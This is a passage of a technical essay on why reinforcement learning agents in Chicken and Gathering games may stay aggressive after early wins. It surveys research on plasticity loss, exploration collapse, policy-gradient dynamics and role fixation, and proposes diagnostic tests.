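Primacy bias concerns the influence of the earliest data, while loss of plasticity is a broader decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, whatever it learned first. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this decline outside reinforcement learning by training networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks didn't get harder.

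They also trained a simulated ant to walk, using PPO. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although the environment hadn't changed. PPO keeps no replay buffer, so repeated sampling of old transitions can't explain the collapse. The network of a hawk-playing agent trained with PPO could therefore stop learning without having overfitted to its first wins through replay.

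One symptom is the dormant neuron, a unit in the network whose output is close to zero for almost every input. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of dormant neurons in deep Q-networks rises steadily during training, and faster at higher replay ratios. Most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. When the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of stored data, dormancy still rose if the agents kept revising their own training targets, but fell if the targets were fixed. The main cause therefore seems to be the moving targets rather than the changing data. In a game between learners, opponents that keep changing would make the targets move more, though the researchers did not test this.

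Sokar and colleagues also trained a network with many dormant neurons to reproduce the outputs of an agent that played well. The network got worse as training went on, while a fresh network given the same task kept improving. Poor exploration couldn't explain the old network's trouble learning a new target, because it was given the outputs it had to reproduce.

Primacy bias and loss of plasticity are harder to tell apart by timing than their definitions suggest. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity throughout training by adding random offsets to a network's outputs and checking how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates. In the two hardest tasks, plasticity fell most steeply very early, and adding noise to the agent's observations made it fall further. On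 quadruped-run with heavy noise, the action values also diverged, and the agent didn't recover. On a humanoid walking task with the same noise, the agents still did poorly even though the action values didn't diverge.

In PPO, shrinking exploration can produce what looks like a fault in the network. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. The network outputs an average action, and the agent samples around it with a spread σ. The updates become more abrupt as σ approaches zero, because the size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness of the loss surface grows as 1/σ².

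Grieco and colleagues reran the ant experiment with friction that changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed, along with its σ, while L2 regularization prevented both. When they trained PPO without regularization but made σ follow the same course as in the regularized runs, it did about as well, so the regularization had apparently worked by maintaining exploration. Their mathematics covers only continuous actions, so it doesn't apply directly to Chicken, which has two discrete moves. The result is still a reason to log the exploration rate before attributing a PPO agent's failure to its network.

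If A has lost plasticity in general, it should also be slow to learn tasks unrelated to aggression. In Gathering, a researcher could move the apples to another part of the map and compare how quickly a copy of A and a fresh agent learn to find them. If the copy learns as quickly as the fresh agent but keeps firing at rivals who no longer give way, a general loss of plasticity probably doesn't explain the firing.

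### What carries over to an agent that wins

The original experiments on primacy bias measured low returns on control tasks. When a primed robot fails to run, the failure is obvious because an identical robot without priming succeeds. A successful hawk, however, has high returns. As long as B yields, A earns 4 per round, the highest payoff in Chicken, so a bias cannot have lowered its returns.

The replay arithmetic carries over unchanged because it depends only on how the agent samples its buffer. A network could also still stop responding to new data, but low reward no longer works as the warning sign. *AltNet* (2025), which treats primacy bias as one facet of plasticity loss, uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity because the underlying cause is still unknown. This stand-in is misleading for a hawk, which could lose all its plasticity and still earn 4 as long as its opponents yield.

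Results on easier tasks are consistent with this. On cheetah-run, where the ordinary agent learned reliably, Nikishin and colleagues saw no sign that primacy bias was a problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that on walker-run, their easiest task, agents with less plasticity tended to score slightly higher. They suggest that those agents had settled early on simple behaviour. The relation was weak and the explanation is a guess, but a hawk that wins early may similarly have a rigid network and still score very well.

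Rigidity becomes harmful once the opponents change. If B starts playing hawk in 80% of rounds, A earns 0.8 per round with hawk and would earn 1.4 with dove. A then forgoes over 40% of what it could earn, and the case again resembles the control tasks. The researcher still couldn't detect the loss from A's reward alone without knowing what dove would have earned.

The hawk's data also have a different flaw from the failing robot's. The robot gathered poor experience because it performed poorly, whereas the hawk, because it is winning, gathers plenty of good experience of playing hawk and very little of playing dove.

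The closest published case of early outcomes shaping an agent's behaviour as well as its score involves excessive caution, not aggression. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents heavily penalised early in training stayed overly cautious afterwards, and links this to the narrow range of experience they gather when penalties discourage exploration. In Chicken, this fits B better than A. B may have lost a few early clashes, learned to play dove, and never revised its estimate of hawk's value. Tests for overfitting should therefore cover B's network as well as A's.

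### Running the swap test on a hawk

To use the buffer swap as a diagnostic for aggression, researchers can train a fresh network on the hawk's stored experience and see whether it becomes a hawk too. None of the studies described above did this, so the procedure and its interpretation are inferences from the robot experiments.

The researcher first saves A's buffer and freezes a copy of its opponents so that they stop learning. The researcher then makes A play dove for a few hundred test rounds to see whether dove earns more than hawk against these opponents. If hawk earns more, a healthy network should choose hawk too, so the test can't reveal a fault.

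If dove earns more, the researcher trains several fresh networks, each starting from different random weights, on the saved buffer. They play no new rounds, which removes the uncertainty left by the original experiment. A copy of A trains on the same buffer for the same number of updates. Without this copy, any difference between a fresh network and A could come from either the fresh weights or the additional training. Then all the networks play the frozen opponents with exploration switched off.

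| Fresh networks | Copy of A after further training | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Hawk | The buffer supports dove, and A's network can't learn it |
| Dove | Dove | A's network can still learn and needed more updates |
| Hawk | Hawk | The stored experience itself leads to hawk |
| Some hawk, some dove | Hawk | The buffer doesn't settle the matter |

The result in the top row would be good evidence of a fault in A's network, but it wouldn't show that early wins caused it. Runaway values or a general loss of plasticity would give the same result. The ceiling on action values and the moved apples can help distinguish these causes.

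The test is most likely to mislead when the buffer holds few peaceful encounters. If A has never played dove, the data contain no information about what dove earns, and a fresh network's estimate for it comes from its random initial weights. If the stored rounds are all hawk against dove, as in the worked example, every fresh network will learn to play hawk, regardless of what dove would have earned. If they are all hawk against hawk, the values of both actions end up near zero, and some fresh networks will choose dove by chance, which could be mistaken for evidence of overfitting.

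A modest exploration rate solves this in Chicken. With epsilon at 0.1, A still plays dove in about 5% of rounds. In Gathering, peace requires an agent to hold its fire for several steps in a row. With the same epsilon and eight actions, an agent whose preferred action is to fire does something else on 8.75% of steps, so it will hold its fire for five steps in a row about five times in a million. Q-learning can in principle work out the value of a longer truce from single peaceful steps, but it would have to estimate values for states the agent has almost never visited. The researcher should count peaceful encounters in the buffer before training anything.

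Even a buffer with many dove rounds can be unrepresentative if B had already learned to yield when A collected them. Dove then earned 3 and hawk earned 4, so a fresh network will correctly learn hawk. This result rules out a fault in how A's network learned from its data, but it doesn't show how either action would do against an opponent that resists. Whether B's yielding sustains A's aggression needs a separate test, on the opponents. If B yielded for most of the buffer and has only recently begun to resist, the fresh networks will average over both periods and may become hawks even though dove now earns more. Training a second set of fresh networks on only the recent rounds should reveal this. If they become doves while the first set became hawks, old data are sustaining the aggression, and a shorter buffer might be enough to end it.

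A network trained on stored data can't correct its overestimates of poor actions by trying them. Hussing and colleagues reduced runaway values during priming by adding a penalty that kept the policy close to the actions in the buffer. In a swap test on a hawk, those actions are mostly hawk, so the penalty would spoil the result by training the fresh network to copy the behaviour under investigation. Rescaling the features instead avoids this problem.

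PPO agents have no replay buffer to swap, but a researcher could instead use the teaching experiment by Sokar and colleagues. This would involve training a separate agent to play dove well, then training both a copy of A and a fresh network to imitate it. If the copy of A learns much more slowly than the fresh network, A's network has a problem. If both learn equally well, A's network can represent dove, and A probably plays hawk because of its experience or its opponents.

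Before trusting a negative result, a researcher can use heavy priming to check that the test detects overfitting. The researcher trains a new agent on 100 early hawk wins for 100,000 updates, lets it play normally against an opponent that resists, with enough exploration to fill its buffer with dove rounds, and then runs the swap. If the primed agent still plays hawk and the fresh networks learn dove, the test works. If the primed agent switches to dove by itself, even this much training on early wins wasn't enough to lock in aggression in that game.

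## Testing whether the agent has stopped trying alternatives

An agent whose network works properly can still stay aggressive if it stops getting peaceful experience. The buffer swap can't detect this if the buffer holds hardly any dove rounds. The researcher therefore also has to find out how often A still plays dove, and whether it stopped trying too early.

### How exploration shrinks

An epsilon schedule reduces exploration over time, regardless of what the agent has learned. Leibo and colleagues' schedule ends with epsilon at 0.1, so a Gathering agent then takes each of its seven non-preferred actions with probability 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

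At that rate the agent still tries the peaceful option often if it takes one step. But suppose the agent has to turn away from a rival and walk to another patch of apples, which takes five particular moves, none of which it currently prefers. At epsilon 1.0 the sequence comes up in 0.125⁵ of attempts, or about 3 in 100,000. At epsilon 0.1 it comes up in 0.0125⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion. Over 40 million steps, it would occur roughly 1,200 times at the higher epsilon and almost certainly never at the lower one. If epsilon fell evenly over the whole run, half of all occurrences would come in the first 12% of it, when the rival is also moving mostly at random.

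These figures are a worst case. If the agent already prefers three of the five moves, the probability at epsilon 0.1 rises to about 1 in 8,400. Not firing for five steps is also much more likely than any particular sequence, since seven of the eight actions don't fire.

Softmax choice can narrow without a schedule, because its probabilities depend on the gap between the actions' values. In the opening example, with the temperature held at 1, A's three wins with hawk would cut its chance of playing dove from 50% to 12%, then 5%, then 3%.

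The narrowing is much faster if the values include future rewards. With a discount of 0.99, each win adds nearly 2 points to hawk's value, because each update builds on the value hawk has already gained. After five wins in a row, hawk's value is 9.9 and A plays dove about once in 20,000 rounds. Without future rewards, A would still play dove 2% of the time after the same five wins. Most of the larger gap between hawk and dove arises because dove's value isn't updated while A isn't playing it. Against an opponent that always yields, the true values are 400 for hawk and 399 for dove, since playing dove once loses only a single point and A can go back to hawk afterwards. With a gap of 1, A would still play dove in 27% of rounds.

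Kianercy and Galstyan note that an agent rarely updates its value estimates for actions it rarely plays. Their equations omit this problem by assuming that all values update at the same rate, so their critical exploration rate may be too optimistic for an agent that has almost stopped playing dove.

Exploration may also shrink when no designer sets it. Mintz and Fu (2022), in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, let exploration rates evolve in simulated populations playing two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the rates only fell, even though populations that explored more earned more on average. In Hawk-Dove they either drifted or fell, depending on the penalty for fighting. Tuning exploration by each agent's own reward could have a similar effect.

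### Why a rare action stays rare

A policy-gradient agent raises the probability of whatever earned more than its average. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write out the update for an agent that faces the same choice again and again. Each action a has a score θ(a), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π(a). The update is

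new θ(a) = old θ(a) + η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where η is the step size, r(a) is the reward for action a, and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The difference r(a) − r̄ is the action's advantage. The update multiplies it by the action's own probability, so an excellent action that the agent almost never takes barely moves.

Suppose A faces an opponent that always plays hawk, so that dove earns 1 and hawk earns 0. If A plays dove half the time, one update raises dove's score by 0.25η. If A plays dove once in 1,000 rounds, the rise is about 0.001η, although dove is better than hawk by exactly as much as before. With a step size of 0.4, which Mei and colleagues use, recovery takes this long:

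| Starting probability of dove | Updates until A plays dove half the time (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 137 |
| 0.1% | 1,270 |
| 0.01% | 12,500 |

The table assumes exact updates that average over both actions. An agent that learns from samples finds out about dove only when it plays dove. A single success would more than double dove's probability, but an agent starting at 0.1% waits 1,000 rounds on average for the first one.

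A third action can slow learning further. Mei and colleagues ran the exact update on three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both of their runs, the agent started by taking the worst action 94% of the time. When it started with the best action at 5% and the second-best at 1%, it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped those two figures, the probability of the best action fell at first. The agent moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

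Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the bad third action. It lowers the average reward, so the second-best action looks better than average, and because the agent takes that action often, its score rises quickly. The best action has a larger advantage, but the agent rarely takes it, so its score falls further behind. In Gathering, useless moves such as walking into an empty corner could make firing look better than average in the same way. Two-action Chicken has no third action, so it is a poor test for this effect.

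With exact updates and a separate score for each action, this is only a delay. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy always reaches the best action eventually, and that the remaining loss after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever had. For c = 0.001, the guarantee becomes useful only after millions of updates. If training stops before then, the delay will look just like lock-in.

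### Committing too early

Learning from samples can turn the delay into a permanent commitment. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied how this depends on the baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before updating. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

In one paper's experiment, an agent chose between two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0, with the baseline set to −1. Even a reward of 0 was above this baseline, so the agent became more likely to repeat whichever action it had just taken. The experiment had 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended up on the action that gave no reward. The paper calls this behaviour committal.

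In another experiment, Chung and colleagues used actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 to compare two baselines that made the updates equally noisy. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline found the best action, so noise can't explain the difference.

Both experiments used natural policy gradients, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the action taken. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for ordinary policy gradients in the two-action problem. Whether the agent keeps trying the neglected action depends on how fast that action's probability shrinks while the agent keeps drawing the other one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) formalises this speed as the committal rate. If the probability shrinks as 1/t, the agent can expect to try the neglected action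 about 14 times in a million rounds, more than half of them in the first thousand, and it never stops trying it altogether. If the probability shrinks as 1/t², the agent can expect fewer than two tries, however long it runs.

Chicken's payoffs are never negative, so a policy-gradient agent with no baseline reinforces almost everything it does. The exception is hawk against hawk, which gives a reward of 0 and therefore no update. If an agent playing hawk started meeting another hawk every round, its policy wouldn't shift away from hawk until it happened to play dove.

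PPO agents normally use a learned estimate of future reward as their baseline, so early wins could help A abandon hawk when it stops working. If A has learned to expect 4 and suddenly earns 0, the result is 4 below the baseline, which pushes A strongly away from hawk until the baseline adjusts. This follows from the update rule, but Chung and colleagues didn't test it against opponents that change.

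They also prove that the policy converges to the best action if the agent keeps sampling every action with a large enough probability and corrects its updates for this sampling. In simple fixed problems, a minimum exploration rate therefore keeps the agent from committing permanently to a worse action, though how long it takes to recover depends on how high that minimum is.

### The hot stove effect

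Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that a learner that keeps choosing what it rates highly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps getting new evidence about those options, but not its underestimates, because it has stopped collecting evidence about the others. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, not even a cold one. They sought to explain organisations' resistance to risk and change, which is often attributed to character, by how organisations learn.

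Suppose A faces a fixed opponent that plays hawk in 60% of rounds. A then earns an average of 1.8 from playing dove and 1.6 from playing hawk. A plays two rounds of each action, keeps an average payoff for each, and from then on plays whichever action has the higher average.

If A meets a dove in both of its hawk rounds, it rates hawk at 4, which is far too high. It keeps playing hawk, and the rating sinks towards 1.6. If A received rewards of 3 and 1 in its two dove rounds, it rates dove at 2, so it will typically switch to dove after about ten more rounds, once its hawk rating has fallen below 2.

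Suppose instead that both dove rounds meet a hawk, which happens 36% of the time. A rates dove at 1 and hawk's average settles near 1.6, so A stops playing dove. Dove's average can't rise while A isn't playing it, so A goes back to dove only if a long losing streak brings hawk's average below 1.

So in a fixed environment, early success at aggression isn't enough to lock an agent in. The agent must also have a bad early experience with the alternative, or its policy must commit to aggression before its estimates have settled. A low starting value for the alternative has the same effect as a bad experience, as in the opening example, where A had never tried dove.

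Chicken's payoffs also mean that, other things being equal, the hot stove effect should trap more of these simple learners in peace than in aggression. A hawk round gives a payoff of 0 or 4, and a dove round gives 1 or 3. If A's two hawk rounds both meet a hawk, it rates hawk at 0 and will never play it again, because dove's average can't fall below 1. An agent that gave up dove at an average of 1 can still return to it if hawk's average falls below 1. The effect may therefore explain why B yields better than it explains why A fights.

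Denrell extends the argument to learners that sample an inferior-looking option less often instead of dropping it. A little continued exploration therefore weakens the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Entropy collapse in language models

The policy entropy of a single choice is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is 0.69 for an even split between two actions, 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split and 0.008 for a 999-to-1 split.

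The best current measurements of shrinking entropy come from language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers average the entropy over tokens. These experiments show how quickly a policy-gradient method can stop exploring, but they aren't evidence about aggression because they have no opponents and no aggressive option.

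In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero. This happened with eight updates on each batch of answers and with only one, so the collapse didn't require heavy reuse of data. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of an agent trained to search for information fell more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

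Xu and colleagues analysed the fall in entropy token by token. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it, and early in training the decreases far outweighed the increases. *UloRL* (2025) gives more direct evidence that rewarding likely tokens reduces entropy. When training skipped the tokens in correct answers to which the model already gave a probability above 99%, entropy rose in all three models tested, whereas ordinary training lowered it. Much of the loss apparently came from continuing to reward what the models already did almost every time, as happens to a hawk that keeps winning.

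PPO can also hold back rare actions because it clips its updates. It stops adjusting an action's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion within a batch, commonly 20%, so an action with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the adjustment stops. Xu and colleagues found that most of the updates cut off at this upper limit would have raised entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that suitable clipping limits can prevent collapse without an explicit entropy bonus. The clipping settings of a PPO-trained hawk therefore belong in the log.

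Collapse can also stop learning. *STARE* (2026) describes how a model's answers to the same problem become alike. Under GRPO, if they all earn the same reward, each reward equals the group average, so the update is zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that clipping, repeated updates on old samples and the diversity of the training data all affect entropy. For game-playing agents, the nearest equivalent to data diversity may be the variety of opponents, but this is a guess.

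Low entropy isn't always a fault, because an agent that has found the best action should take it nearly every time. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that premature entropy collapse generally went with worse test results, and that a larger entropy bonus improved them. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still scored 61% on a standard mathematics test with a smaller model and 71% with a larger one (the best result for the larger model was 77%). Across the methods compared, higher entropy did not reliably go with better scores.

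*Long-MDR* (2026) suggests a more useful criterion, which uses reward as well as entropy to distinguish convergence from collapse. Entropy should fall as a policy improves, and the warning sign is a sharp fall while reward is still below what the policy could eventually reach. In mathematics, other training runs give some idea of that reachable reward, but for an aggressive agent, the reward from peaceful play is unknown until someone measures it.

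### Imposing peace

The diagnosis needs two records from training and one experiment afterwards.

The researcher should first log policy entropy, starting from the first episode and separately for situations where aggression is possible. If an agent in Gathering has a rival in view on 10% of steps and always fires on those steps, but wanders with an entropy of 1.5 the rest of the time, its average entropy is 1.35. That average suggests healthy exploration, although the agent never tries holding fire when a rival is in view. With epsilon-greedy agents, the entropy of behaviour mostly reflects the epsilon schedule. Eight actions and an epsilon of 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47 whatever the agent has learned, so logging its action values is more informative.

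The other record is a count of complete peaceful encounters, in which A could have attacked but held off until the end. In Chicken, this is the number of dove rounds. In Gathering, an encounter could begin when a rival comes within range of the beam and end when it leaves. The count adds information that entropy misses in tasks that take several steps, because an agent can make many random moves without ever completing a peaceful encounter. The researcher should also note when the last few peaceful encounters took place, because an estimate of peace from episode 50 may describe opponents that no longer exist.

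The researcher can't tell from either record whether A is making a mistake. To find out, the researcher makes a frozen copy of A play peacefully against frozen opponents, as at the start of the swap test, but also compares what the copy earns with A's own value estimate for peace. This is easy in single-round Chicken. If the opponent plays hawk in 80% of rounds, 100 rounds of each action are usually enough to show that dove earns more (about 1.4 per round, versus 0.8 for hawk). If A's estimate for dove is 0.3, A has underrated peace by more than a point and is losing reward as a result.

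When values include future rewards, an action value for dove assumes that A plays dove once and then returns to its usual policy. To check that value, the researcher should impose a single dove round, let A resume its policy, and add up the discounted rewards that follow. Noise from the later rounds is far larger than the effect of one dove round, so it helps to run a dove branch and a hawk branch from the same saved state with the same random seed. To find out whether lasting peace would earn A more reward, the researcher imposes it throughout and compares the total with A's total under its normal policy. This comparison does not test whether A's estimate for a single dove round was right.

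In Gathering, the simplest way to prevent aggression is to block the beam. But an agent that has always removed its rivals may be bad at collecting apples beside them, so this test can underestimate the reward from peaceful play. If A still earns more with the beam blocked than by firing, the underestimate doesn't matter. Otherwise, one option is to replace A's policy with a peaceful one from another agent, such as those that Leibo and colleagues trained where apples were plentiful.

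| Does imposed peace earn more than aggression? | A's estimate of peace | Recent peaceful encounters | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Far too low | Hardly any | A stopped trying peace too soon |
| Yes | Far too low | Many | A's network isn't learning from them |
| Yes | About right | Any number | A overrates aggression |
| No | Any | Any number | Aggression pays against these opponents |

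The pattern in the third row should be rare in an agent that is still learning, because A keeps collecting evidence about aggression. If it occurs, runaway value estimates or a replay buffer full of old wins could be the cause.

PPO agents have no separate value for each action, but the researcher can compare the return from imposed peace with A's usual return and read the probability of peace from the policy. If peace earns more and A's probability of choosing it is 0.1%, the softmax update explains why A isn't changing. The update also shows roughly how long a change would take, though a deep network may change faster or slower than in the table above because it shares weights between situations.

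Saved copies of A from earlier in training can show when it began to undervalue peace. If an early copy's estimate of the value of peace is about right and a later copy's is far too low, the researcher can look up the peaceful encounters in between. Training with many seeds can also help distinguish the hot stove account from the idea that early wins lock aggression in. If the hot stove account is right, the agents that end up aggressive should be those whose first peaceful encounters went badly, and how well their first attacks went should matter much less.

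## Testing whether aggression is the best reply to opponents who yield

If A earns less when forced to play peacefully than when it is aggressive, it is right to keep playing hawk against its present opponents. But those opponents may yield only because A has long been aggressive towards them, and with a different history they might be the hawks.

### How an early winner teaches its opponent to yield

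Suppose early luck has left A playing hawk in 70% of rounds while B still plays it in half of them. B then earns an average of 1.2 per round from hawk and 1.6 from dove, so if B learns correctly, it will play hawk less often. Once B plays hawk in only 30% of rounds, A earns 2.8 from hawk and 2.4 from dove, so A plays hawk more often, which makes hawk even worse for B.

The process ends in one of Chicken's two stable equilibria, with A always playing hawk and B always playing dove, and neither gains by changing alone. This can still be a poor outcome for the group because, as *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* points out, the average payoff in Hawk-Dove rises with the share of individuals that play dove. Under the payoffs used here, two doves earn 6 between them, while a hawk and a dove earn 5, but A would have to give up a point for the pair to reach the higher total.

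Neither agent has made a learning error. If B had been lucky instead, the same steps would have made B the hawk. A's aggression is therefore both locked in and the best reply to what B now does. The same is true of the agent that goes straight in Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid, as long as the other agent steps aside.

### The critical temperature

Agents that explore never settle into these roles completely, and enough exploration removes the roles. Kianercy and Galstyan worked out how much exploration this takes for two Q-learners that choose actions by softmax.

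Let x be the probability that A plays hawk and y the probability that B does. Hawk earns A an average of 4(1 − y) and dove earns it 3 − 2y, so hawk's advantage is 1 − 2y. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds of playing hawk equals the difference between the two action values divided by the temperature. Once the values have stopped changing, the two probabilities must satisfy

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (1 − 2y)/T₁ and ln(y/(1 − y)) = (1 − 2x)/T₂,

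where T₁ is A's temperature and T₂ is B's.

Both equations hold when x and y are one half, whatever the temperatures. To see whether this even-handed state lasts, suppose B's hawk share slips below one half by a small amount d. Hawk's advantage for A becomes 2d, which raises A's log odds from 0 to 2d/T₁. Near one half, a probability moves by a quarter of the change in its log odds, so A's hawk share rises by d/(2T₁). By the same reasoning, B's share then tends towards a point d/(4T₁T₂) below one half. If this is further than the original slip, the gap keeps growing, which happens when

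T₁ × T₂ < 1/4.

The general stability formula that Kianercy and Galstyan derive gives the same condition. With equal temperatures, the threshold is 0.5. Solving the two equations numerically shows how far apart the agents end up:

| Temperature of both agents | Hawk share of one agent | Hawk share of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% |
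| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Below the threshold, which agent ends up in the middle column depends on where they start. Above it, both agents end up playing hawk half the time wherever they start. In the opening example, A's three wins left it playing hawk 97% of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 29% for B. If both agents kept that temperature, under these equations they would each return to 50%, and the early wins would have no lasting effect.

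When the two agents' temperatures differ, stability depends only on the product of the temperatures. If B's temperature is 0.25, A's has to exceed 1 before the fixed roles disappear. An agent that explores a lot can therefore still end up in a fixed role if its opponent explores very little. With A's temperature at 1 and B's at 0.2, A plays hawk 66% of the time and B 17% in one stable outcome, while A plays hawk 34% of the time and B 83% in the other.

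The critical temperature also scales with the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies it by ten. A temperature in a training log is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

The equations also give the speed at which the roles form. With both temperatures at 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.01, a lead of 50.1% to 49.9% grows to 90% against 10% in about 680 rounds. This takes about 450 rounds from 51% to 49%, and about 220 from 60% to 40%. The size of an early lead therefore has only a modest effect on how soon the roles form, and settled roles after 1,000 rounds don't show that one agent started with a large advantage.

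Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two such learners always converge to fixed strategies at any positive temperature, as long as the values of both actions update equally fast.

### What random fluctuation adds

These equations replace individual rounds with averages, so two agents that start out identical stay identical, even at a temperature where the slightest difference would make them diverge. Real agents learn from individual rounds, where chance makes their experiences differ.

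Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated two identical learners playing Hawk-Dove with this luck included. For each action, a learner keeps a running total of what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, and it chooses by softmax on the totals. It updates the totals after every batch of N rounds, using the batch average, so a larger batch means less noise.

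In one set of runs, both learners started with a 10% probability of playing hawk. Both probabilities first rose towards one half, as the averaged equations predict. Small differences in what the learners had sampled then made the probabilities diverge, until one learner always played hawk and the other always played dove. Which one became the hawk was random. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues call this "fixation", after the term in evolutionary biology for one type taking over a population.

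Larger batches delay fixation but don't prevent it. The time to fixation grows only with the logarithm of the batch size N, because noise has to create just a small initial difference, which the game then amplifies. With the settings in these simulations, a batch ten times larger should add about 460 updates.

To analyse the early stage, Realpe-Gomez and colleagues started both learners' probabilities at exactly one half and measured the escape time, which is how long the gap between them takes to reach a given size. In their approximation, each update widens the gap by a constant proportion and adds new noise, so a chance difference in the first update has longer to grow than one in the thousandth. With their settings, about half of the variance in the eventual lead comes from the first 140 updates. Full fixation, which they define as both probabilities being within 0.00001 of 0 or 1, takes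 at least 2,300 updates.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that early results matter more than later ones. It doesn't depend on primacy bias, because these learners weight all past rounds equally. The early rounds decide the roles because of how the two agents react to each other.

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues also let the learners forget a fixed proportion of their totals at each update. Above a critical rate of forgetting, neither agent took on a role, and each one's chance of playing hawk fluctuated around one half. Below it, roles formed but the agents did not always keep to them, and the hawk sometimes played dove. Forgetting keeps the totals small, so it has the same effect as a higher temperature. Their payoffs give hawk half the advantage it has in the opening example, and when adjusted for this difference, their critical rate matches the threshold of 0.5 exactly.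 Forgetting therefore prevents lock-in here by keeping the agents' choices random. Erasing the record of the first wins would not be enough if the later totals could still grow large.

The roles also require two separate learners. When Realpe-Gomez and colleagues simulated a single evolving population, it stayed near half hawks and half doves for a time that grew exponentially with the population's size. The closest equivalent in deep reinforcement learning is a group of agents that all use the same policy. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the identifiers that told agents apart, which made their policies fully symmetric. The agents still failed to coordinate, but now because their identical updates amplified noise. Two agents with the same policy can't become a hawk and a dove in Chicken, so mixed results from such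 agents may come from unstable training and aren't evidence of roles.

### Pecking orders among six agents

The populations that Rachum and colleagues trained are the best published evidence that deep networks also behave this way. Their game, Chicken Coop, has harsher payoffs than the opening example. A hawk earns 5 against a dove, and the dove loses 2. Two doves earn nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. Playing hawk is better only if the opponent plays hawk in less than 5/13 of rounds, about 38%. Against an opponent that always plays hawk, a subordinate that fights back loses 10 instead of 2.

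Each agent had its own network and trained only with the other five in its population. Its hawk share settled near one of several evenly spaced levels, depending on how many of the others it dominated. The level each agent reached looked arbitrary, since most of the 248 hierarchies each appeared in only one population and the most common ones appeared in only three.

Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which one agent dominates a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Far more would have contained one if chance had decided each pair separately. Six agents form 15 pairs, whose outcomes can combine in 32,768 ways, and only 720 of these (about 2%) have no cycles. An agent that dominated one opponent must therefore have been more likely to dominate others. What it learned against one opponent may have carried over to the next, as in a winner effect, or its initial weights may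 have made it more inclined to play hawk against everyone. Rachum and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

Rachum and colleagues tested whether the agents need to recognise one another. In each round, an agent saw its opponent's true label with a set probability and a random label otherwise. They tried eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100%, with ten populations at each. The gap between the hawk shares of two agents that met shrank as the labels became less reliable.

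Recognition allows an agent to dominate some opponents and yield to others, but agents can keep fixed roles without it. Suppose two of the six agents always play hawk, the other four always play dove, and nobody can tell anyone apart. Playing hawk is the better choice only when an agent meets hawks in fewer than 38% of its rounds. A dove meets a hawk in 40% of its rounds, so it does best to stay a dove, while a hawk meets the other hawk in only 20% and does best to stay a hawk. Unreliable labels can therefore break up a pecking order and still leave some agents permanently aggressive.

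Replayed early wins can't explain these hierarchies, because PPO keeps no replay buffer. But each pair of agents meets only about 100 times in each batch of episodes, so luck could still have a large effect. Luck may also explain why ranks sometimes changed at higher learning rates, where larger updates could let a bad run make an agent abandon its role, but nobody has tested this.

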